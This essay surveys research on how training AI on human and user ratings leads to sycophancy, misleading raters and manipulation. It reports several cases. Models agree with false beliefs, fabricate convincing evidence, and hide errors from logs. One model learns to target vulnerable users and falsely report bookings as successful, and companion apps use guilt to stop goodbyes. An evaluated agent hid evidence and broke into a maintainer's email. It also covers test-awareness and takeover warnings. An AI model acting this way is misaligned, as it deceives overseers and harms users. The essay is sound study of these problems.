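Raters can also favour a false answer when they aren't defending a belief of their own. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared corrections with persuasive answers that agreed with the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 rated the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves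 and couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts for each. Even so, the result for bare corrections resembles TIPS's poor showing with its truthful "I don't know".

Training on these preferences had mixed effects. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, wrong answers that matched the user's suggestion became less common. The reward model still picked more sycophantic answers than it did when prompted with a request for the truth.

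### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

The update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change was the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its second report, on 2 May, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the shift.

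The results of OpenAI's automated tests before the update's release were generally good, and in a small trial, ChatGPT users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the checks before release didn't include a test for it.

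The company went with the favourable numbers despite a few experts' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as a result. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

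The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the model, as the thumbs ratings had in training. A fault that people enjoyed would look like an improvement both times. The expert testers were instead judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI's designers intended. Shieber had similarly objected to tricks that the judges of the 1991 contest enjoyed.

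The episode is suggestive but incomplete evidence that ratings cause sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no results for a model trained with the thumbs signal alone or with everything except that signal. Meta's experiment with hearts gives better evidence of cause because it varied the weight on users' approval, but it measured cheerfulness and goodbyes, not agreement with false claims.

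Some users protested when OpenAI later removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) mentions a backlash from users who had come to depend on the model, alongside lawsuits over reinforced delusions and deaths. The protests show that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but not whether they missed its agreement, its warmth or just its familiar manner. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update by then. People who were glad that GPT-4o was removed also had less reason to speak up.

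### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is easiest to count when it produces factual mistakes, but it also occurs when people ask chatbots for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on such requests. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

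The researchers then ran three experiments in the United States, with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to disapprove of those actions.

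| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, endorsement raised people's belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with disapproval, and lowered their willingness to apologise or change by half a point. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

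People nevertheless rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher. In the live chat, they also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described it as objective or fair. A warm, humanlike tone did not significantly change how much the replies influenced people's judgement. People trusted a reply less when told that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but it influenced them as much. Fogg and Nass had found something similar with praise that people knew was empty.

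The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from criticism rather than flattery. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live chat, nobody could check who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Apart from the letters, which were never part of a real reconciliation, the experiments measured only what people intended shortly afterwards.

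The result still supports the link between ratings and sycophancy. If a thumbs-up reflects how good an answer seems at that moment, users will give more thumbs-ups to the chatbot that takes their side. But each participant saw only one kind of reply. The endorsing replies seldom considered the other person's feelings, and a rater who saw both kinds side by side might notice the difference.

### Is sycophancy falling?

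AI companies have reported less sycophancy on their own tests. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also noted a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that counts only undeserved agreement would miss this increase, and a model that disagreed with everybody would get the best score. Sonnet 5 also seemed better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested, although Anthropic found that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

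OpenAI's models have also improved on one measure. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, part of a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before answering. Lower is better, and the two GPT-5 scores are 64% and 72% below GPT-4o's.

Another test points the other way. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* gives these rates from April 2026:

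| Model | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16% |

With 100 items per model, chance could explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1, but probably not the 19-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. Both sets of results are second-hand, and the two tests clearly measure different things.

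In the broadest recent comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement, using tactics such as flattery, hostility and emotional pressure, and sent them to 14 models. These included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as older models such as GPT-4o. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models close to zero. An AI grader identified the inappropriate agreement, and its judgements matched the researchers' about 92% of the time.

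The models were worst at correcting the users who most needed it. They agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement, but with only 14.0% of those that showed a lot.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Many assistants now store this kind of information about their users, so tests that start with an empty conversation may underestimate how sycophantic a model is with its regular users. OpenAI had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that it did so generally.

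Sycophancy has therefore not fallen consistently across models. Some developers have reduced it sharply on the tests they track, and the lowest rates show that a widely used model can hardly ever agree inappropriately, even on a demanding test. Other models released around the same time still often agree inappropriately. None of these tests covers the most capable models of late 2026.

### Sycophancy before any ratings

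Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning. If ratings were the main cause, sycophancy should be rare before a model has been trained on them. It has at least two other plausible sources. A model that has learned to predict human writing may continue a confident claim with agreement because human writing often does. The model is then trained on example answers that teach it to follow instructions, and it may learn to follow the user's opinions too.

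Yang and colleagues compared three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. In the first of three tests, a user challenged a correct answer about mathematics or medicine with increasingly forceful arguments. The second measured how often a model shared the opinions a user had expressed on politics, philosophy or language research, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured emotional validation, reluctance to give direct guidance and acceptance of the user's assumptions in conversations about personal advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers.

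| Test | Model | After learning from text | After example answers | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
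| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. The models were already about as sycophantic after training on example answers as they were at the end. In the advice test, most of the increase came between the first two columns. The largest late rise, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage that used no human raters and rewarded answers a program could check.

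The amount of data may help explain this, since the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanied agreement, and measured how strongly different training data triggered it. Example answers and preference data triggered it about equally on average, but the four strongest sources in each model were all collections of example answers. The ones that triggered it most strongly tended to be subjective and full of words such as "glad" and "fun".

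This does not rule out human ratings as a cause. AI models already trained on preferences had written many of the example answers, so a model can inherit sycophancy from ratings of another model's answers before anyone rates its own. As a first check, Yang and colleagues measured a set of human preferences from Stanford, which triggered the pattern less than either kind of data had. But they could not inspect how the models that wrote the examples had been trained. Within the preference data, the preferred answers triggered the pattern more than the rejected ones in all three models.

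### Why the comparisons disagree

Other comparisons of models before and after this training contradict one another. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B changed 81% of its correct answers under a misleading cue before alignment training and 58% afterwards. That training included both example answers and preferences. Three of the other five models also changed their correct answers significantly less often after training. But *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that before alignment training, four of five models changed their answers only 0.2 to 4% as often as they did afterwards.

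The format of the questions explains part of the conflict. Models trained only to predict text do badly when researchers present questions as a chat. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, four such models rarely answered correctly in that format, and the result reversed for three of them.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a further explanation. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, and separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far a suggestion moved it:

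lead = ln P(own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The suggestion can become the model's answer only if its push is at least as large as the original answer's lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a lead of 2.1. Another gives them 60% and 30%, a lead of 0.7. A push of 1.5 changes the second model's answer but not the first's, although both gave the suggestion the same weight.

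Later training made the leads between two and twenty times larger, so a trained model can change its answer less often even if the user sways it just as much. Even before this training, the models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each model and set of questions, and the order was the same before and after training in 196 of 200 cases. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found that the ten components of Llama 3.1 8B most involved in adopting a user's opinion had almost identical effects before and after the model learned to follow instructions.

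When the user responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the untrained models mostly kept their answers. Every trained model changed its answer more often than its untrained version, and most sometimes did so even when they had strongly favored their original answer. Trained models changed their answers even more often when the user named an alternative. They followed "I think the answer is B" on 61 to 100% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly when it came after their answer, compared with 12 to 52% when it came before.

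The untrained models in Yang and colleagues' challenge test gave in far more often, but those challenges came with arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reason. Models seem to learn from text to defer to what they read, and to learn during later training to give in to a bare objection. But ratings are not always the cause. Tülu 3 gave in most after training on example answers, and training on preferences then made it give in less, while OLMo 2 gave in more after each stage.

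The prediction is therefore too simple an account of where sycophancy starts. Ratings that favour agreement can strengthen it, as Shapira and colleagues show mathematically, and probably did so in GPT-4o. They can also fail to remove it. Sharma and colleagues pointed out that if Claude 2's reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have trained it out, but Claude 2 remained sycophantic. All the stage-by-stage evidence comes from open models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the relative importance of the causes may differ in larger commercial models.

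### When an AI does the rating

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to score answers, but this doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking instructions for 20 desirable values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded responding to users in ways that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

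The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and trained another copy with instructions that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than the other copy in all 20 cases. The average difference was small, 39.9% against 36.9%, but it had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they expected them to cause problems. With 20 values picked at random, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often in some cases and less often in others.

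## Misleading and manipulating the people who rate

People can sometimes tell when an answer flatters them, but they can't mark down a falsehood they can't detect. Contest entrants relied on this. Judges saw only what appeared on the screen, so Hutchens could use evasive replies to hide HeX's lack of understanding. If training works the same way, raters who can't check an answer will reward it for seeming right, and models will become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

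### Wrong answers that raters believed

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

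The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Arena votes. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot had relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

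| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Answers that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

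The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first column, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort.

The reading model invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments could start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one argument about open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. After training, the programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate, readable parts. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but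 only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find because the code was laid out more clearly.

Contest programs usually stayed vague, because a judge can't disprove a claim that a program never makes. The trained reading model gave exact figures instead. Its raters had to decide whether an answer was correct, so a vague argument would probably have failed, and they had little time to check a precise one. The tangled code is closer to the contest programs' vagueness, since both made it harder to see what had gone wrong.

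### Could the model have learned the truth?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argued that the experiment had given the model little chance to be right. They had planned to build on the work, but their trained copy of the reading model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, and GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible.

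Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation, and that judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help deciding who was right, and that the 2024 paper did not mention the cuts. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which could itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

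They then repeated the training with Arena votes, but used a newer model, gave it the full passages and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the lack of reasoning may also have contributed to the original result.

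Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters or retrain the programming model. Their criticism doesn't change the finding that people accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers, but it makes the experiment weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give both models the text they need. The two results are compatible if a model learns to persuade when nothing in its training rewards the truth. In a further test by Wen's team, models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled raters far less often.

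### A rater who sees only the log

Many assistants now do things the user never sees, such as searching the web or running commands. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does when a rater sees only part of what happened. In their main example, an assistant is asked to install software, and the rater reads a log of the results. The assistant can skip the installation, attempt it openly, or attempt it with a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

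To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and skipping the job is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the job. The rater therefore values such a log at 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2.

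| What the assistant does | Average value to the rater | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | −1.2 | 0 |
| Attempts it and shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Attempts it and hides errors | 4.4 | 2 |

The open attempt is best for the user, but training on this rater's judgements favours hiding the errors. The open attempt would score higher only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, as long as the assistant occasionally tries the command and gets better ratings when it does.

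Lang and colleagues also proved a general result. A rater can overestimate what an assistant achieved or underestimate it, so on average:

apparent value − true value = overestimate − underestimate

If training settles on behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is really worse, the rater must be overestimating it more than the best behaviour or underestimating it less. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification when it makes the real result worse. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next step.

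Lang and colleagues suggested adjusting training to account for what raters could not see. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted version found it in three, one of them by luck. But the method requires knowing what raters believe about events they didn't see, and sometimes even that isn't enough to work out what they want.

Julia's excuse that a message had scrolled off the screen worked because the other person could not see whether it was true, which is also why hiding errors works in Lang and colleagues' example. Mauldin wrote Julia's excuse himself, but in that example the model learns to hide errors through training.

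### Training on simulated users

Carroll's doubts about the reading experiment did not extend to training on users' own ratings, which he had already studied. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users, played by language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards those rated especially high and away from those rated especially low. The model had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at the start.

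| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk resembling therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking had failed | To report success, ignore the failure or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a harmful choice | The user making the choice and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
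| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These habits appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The booking setting closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example, because the user could not see the booking system fail. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then tried to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety training data had little effect, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to try to talk users out of their trips instead, since a failed booking no longer mattered if the user dropped the plan. For example,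 it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Contest programs steered judges in much the same way. HeX introduced subjects it had replies for, and Converse kept judges busy with scripted questions. Their programmers chose those subjects in advance, whereas the booking model learned to change the user's mind by trial and error, because doing so was rewarded. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a later study with similar settings, found that simulated users who wanted encouragement gave lower rewards to hedging and deflection, and higher ones to replies that asked questions, as Converse had done.

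### How the model found the vulnerable 2%

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is plausible for the bookings, because nobody could see the failure, but many people who ask for help with a drug problem would be angry if a chatbot told them to keep using. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users in the therapy setting into two groups and had a language model write a short background for each user. Users whose backgrounds implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging their harmful wishes, while those whose backgrounds implied independence rewarded sound advice.

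The model learned to tell the groups apart, encouraging harm in the vulnerable users and giving the others proper advice. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, with little sign that the effect weakened as the group shrank. It also happened when the backgrounds did not describe these users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

The mathematics of RLHF may explain why rarity gave so little protection. In the formula for the balance between reward and penalty, the only rewards that affect an answer's odds are those for answers to the same request. Good ratings from the other 98% of users therefore do not make encouragement less likely for the 2%, provided the model has seen enough of the 2% to tell them apart. Williams and colleagues used a different training method, but it also let the model respond differently to different users.

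Targeting also makes the fault hard to find. A tester who posed as 50 randomly chosen users would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing every vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language detected little change even when every user had rewarded harm, and none when only 2% had. Adding safety data improved the test scores without making the model much safer with vulnerable users, so the tests could have falsely reassured a developer.

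None of the contest programs learned from verdicts which judges were easiest to fool. Eugene Goostman relied on the same stock questions with different judges, and Converse on the same script. MirrorBot came closest, because it fought aggressive players and copied peaceful ones, but it was following a rule Polceanu had written. To learn whom to target, a program would have needed a record of which judges each tactic had worked on and a way to recognise similar judges later.

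### What simulated users can and can't show

The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows that training can teach a chatbot to find and exploit a weakness, but not how many people have that weakness. The advice setting was especially artificial, because users who made the harmful choice had a good experience and then rated the chatbot well. Vulnerable users may also have been easier to recognise than they are in real life, because a model wrote their backgrounds to suggest a particular kind of person. Real people may reveal little about themselves or behave differently from one day to the next.

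Another limitation is that each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, so a user could reward a false booking but would never discover at the airport that they had no ticket. Real users can complain later, although a developer who trains on immediate ratings may not use those complaints. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

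Williams and colleagues argued that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. They did not test it on people because repeated rounds would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They also thought that paid raters would be harder to exploit than users, since a model usually has no information about the rater who will score it. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but it can't identify the gullible ones. Raters who hold their own conversations with the model are easier to exploit, because what they type can reveal that they are gullible.

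### Ratings from real conversations

Evidence from real users shows that the incentive exists outside simulations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Distorted beliefs were the most common kind, with severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait.

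The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those where users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. But where users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, the share was well below average, often because they had come to regret it.

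These ratings suggest that users punish harm only when they notice it and otherwise reward it, as the prediction about uncheckable answers would suggest. The evidence is only a correlation, though, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful one. People who receive exactly the message they asked for may like it because it saves them effort. The flagging model also made mistakes, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

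About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several crises at once. The risk of harm was generally higher when users were more vulnerable. People in crisis may ask more often for reassurance or for someone to make a decision for them, so this pattern doesn't show that Claude had learned to target vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues found that even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

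### Companion chatbots that hold on to users

Makers of companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, often earn more when users talk longer. Many users are young. A survey cited in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that 72% of American teenagers had tried a companion chatbot and 52% used them regularly.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai trained for engagement, using signals that people produced by using its app. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it, and as unengaging if the user left or asked for a different reply. Chai trained a reward model to predict this and used it to send the highest-scoring of several candidate replies. In comparisons involving at least 10,000 new users per group, conversations became up to 70% longer and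 over 30% more users returned. Irvine and colleagues did not analyse how the chosen replies kept people talking, so the gain could have come from better stories, manipulation or both.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at what companions do when someone tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short chats on each of six apps, say goodbye after four exchanges and record the reply. Two people then checked the replies for manipulation, such as guilt, a hint of some secret or a refusal to let the user go. The rates were:

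- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.ai: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%
- Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation: 0%

The difference between Flourish and the other apps suggests that a company's aims matter, but it doesn't suggest that training on engagement taught the other apps these replies. Chai, which had published a description of its engagement training, had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes of the five. Such goodbyes could also come from the fiction and role-play that companion models learn from, or from instructions written by the companies or by users who create characters.

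The tactics worked in an experiment in which 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After an ordinary farewell, they stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion said it had one more thing to say, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Replies that pleaded with the user or described grabbing their arm also kept people longer. De Freitas and colleagues traced the extra messages to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, and found no sign that guilt played a part. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

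The chatbot MGonz kept a stranger typing for an hour and a half in 1989 by making him angry. A thumbs-down button would probably have discouraged that tactic, and De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies to a goodbye made people more inclined to abandon an app and criticise it to others. But a company that counts only messages would record an angry reply as a success. The choice of signal can even reverse what a model learns. Han and colleagues found that training on users' heart reactions made Meta's chatbot say goodbye more often. Training on continued conversation instead rewards a model for preventing goodbyes.

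Chatbots can put stronger pressure on people in longer relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chats. Companions claimed to need the users' care, coaxed them into talking longer and made unwanted sexual advances. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online, so the interviews show that such behaviour happens but not how often. The interviews also can't show whether the companions had learned to apply more pressure to lonelier users.

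### Christiano's warning about graded models

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported his warning that AI could well take control from people by the end of 2029. He and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, described RLHF as a temporary fix. They argued that it gives models a reason to get high scores rather than to help people, and that more capable models are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that models can recognise a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

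Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent working on a challenge posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid the evidence and broke into the maintainer's email. It also created a second agent to pose as a user of the software and vouch for its request.

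The case shows that a model can adapt its deception to a particular person without a programmer writing what it says. But the maintainer was an obstacle to the agent, not someone rating it, and Field does not say what in the agent's training led to this behaviour. The case is therefore better evidence of what current models can do to people than of what models learn from human ratings.

Sceptics can accept the incentive Christiano describes and still doubt that it usually prevails. Chandna and colleagues did not dispute that optimising for approval rewards misleading people, and noted that this had already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback, as it probably did with GPT-4o's April 2025 update. They objected that experiments with faulty training exaggerate how much misleading behaviour ordinary RLHF produces. When they gave the reading model and its reward model the full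 text, telling the truth became the easier way to score well.

Christiano agrees that better grading helps, but expects the benefit to last for only the next few generations of models. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that no current method, on its own, has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Some tasks are also easier to grade well than others. A developer can check whether a program runs or an airline has issued a ticket, but not whether someone who thanked a chatbot for its encouragement will be glad of it a year later.

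## What happens when the judges or the rules change

The organisers of the Loebner Prize also tried to grade programs better. They limited what judges could ask in 1991, removed the limits in 1995, and published sample questions with right answers in 2007. These changes are rough experiments on the entrants' tactics, although the judges and programs often changed at the same time. Daniel Dennett, who chaired the first prize committee, expected the contest to teach little about AI for a long time, but perhaps something about social psychology. Shieber objected that nobody had designed the contest as a controlled experiment.

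### Open questions, same winner

The 1991 rules barred judges from using "trickery or guile," which protected the winner, PC Therapist, a program whose nonsense passed for whimsy. Shieber pointed out that judges could not type gibberish to expose it. The program's author, Joseph Weintraub, suggested asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited that too.

The limit on topics was hard to apply. One referee thought a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo strayed from the topic of Washington. A judge asked Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare enthusiast, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". Clay replied "His brooding" and returned to Shakespeare while the referees behind her worried whether the question was allowed. Shieber argued that a narrow topic did not make the task much easier, because a program still had to understand ordinary language.

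In 1995 judges could ask anything, and all of them worked in the computer industry. PC Therapist won again, but Hutchens wrote, without giving scores, that the programs did considerably worse than before. No judge had mistaken a program for a person in 1994 either, so he probably meant that the programs handled the conversations less well.

Stricter judging can lower every program's score without changing the ranking. Suppose lenient judges give a program that jokes 6 out of 10 and a program that admits ignorance 5, while strict judges give them 3 and 2. The joking program wins either way, so next year's entrants still have a reason to copy it.

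Letting judges raise any subject may even have helped PC Therapist, which could reply to anything, however badly. Thomas Whalen's TIPS had won in 1994 by answering questions on a single subject, but it lost to PC Therapist under the new rule. One contest can't settle this, especially since the judges had changed too. Entrants also adapted quickly. By April 1996, Hutchens had added jokes to HeX for judges who typed sums or nonsense words.

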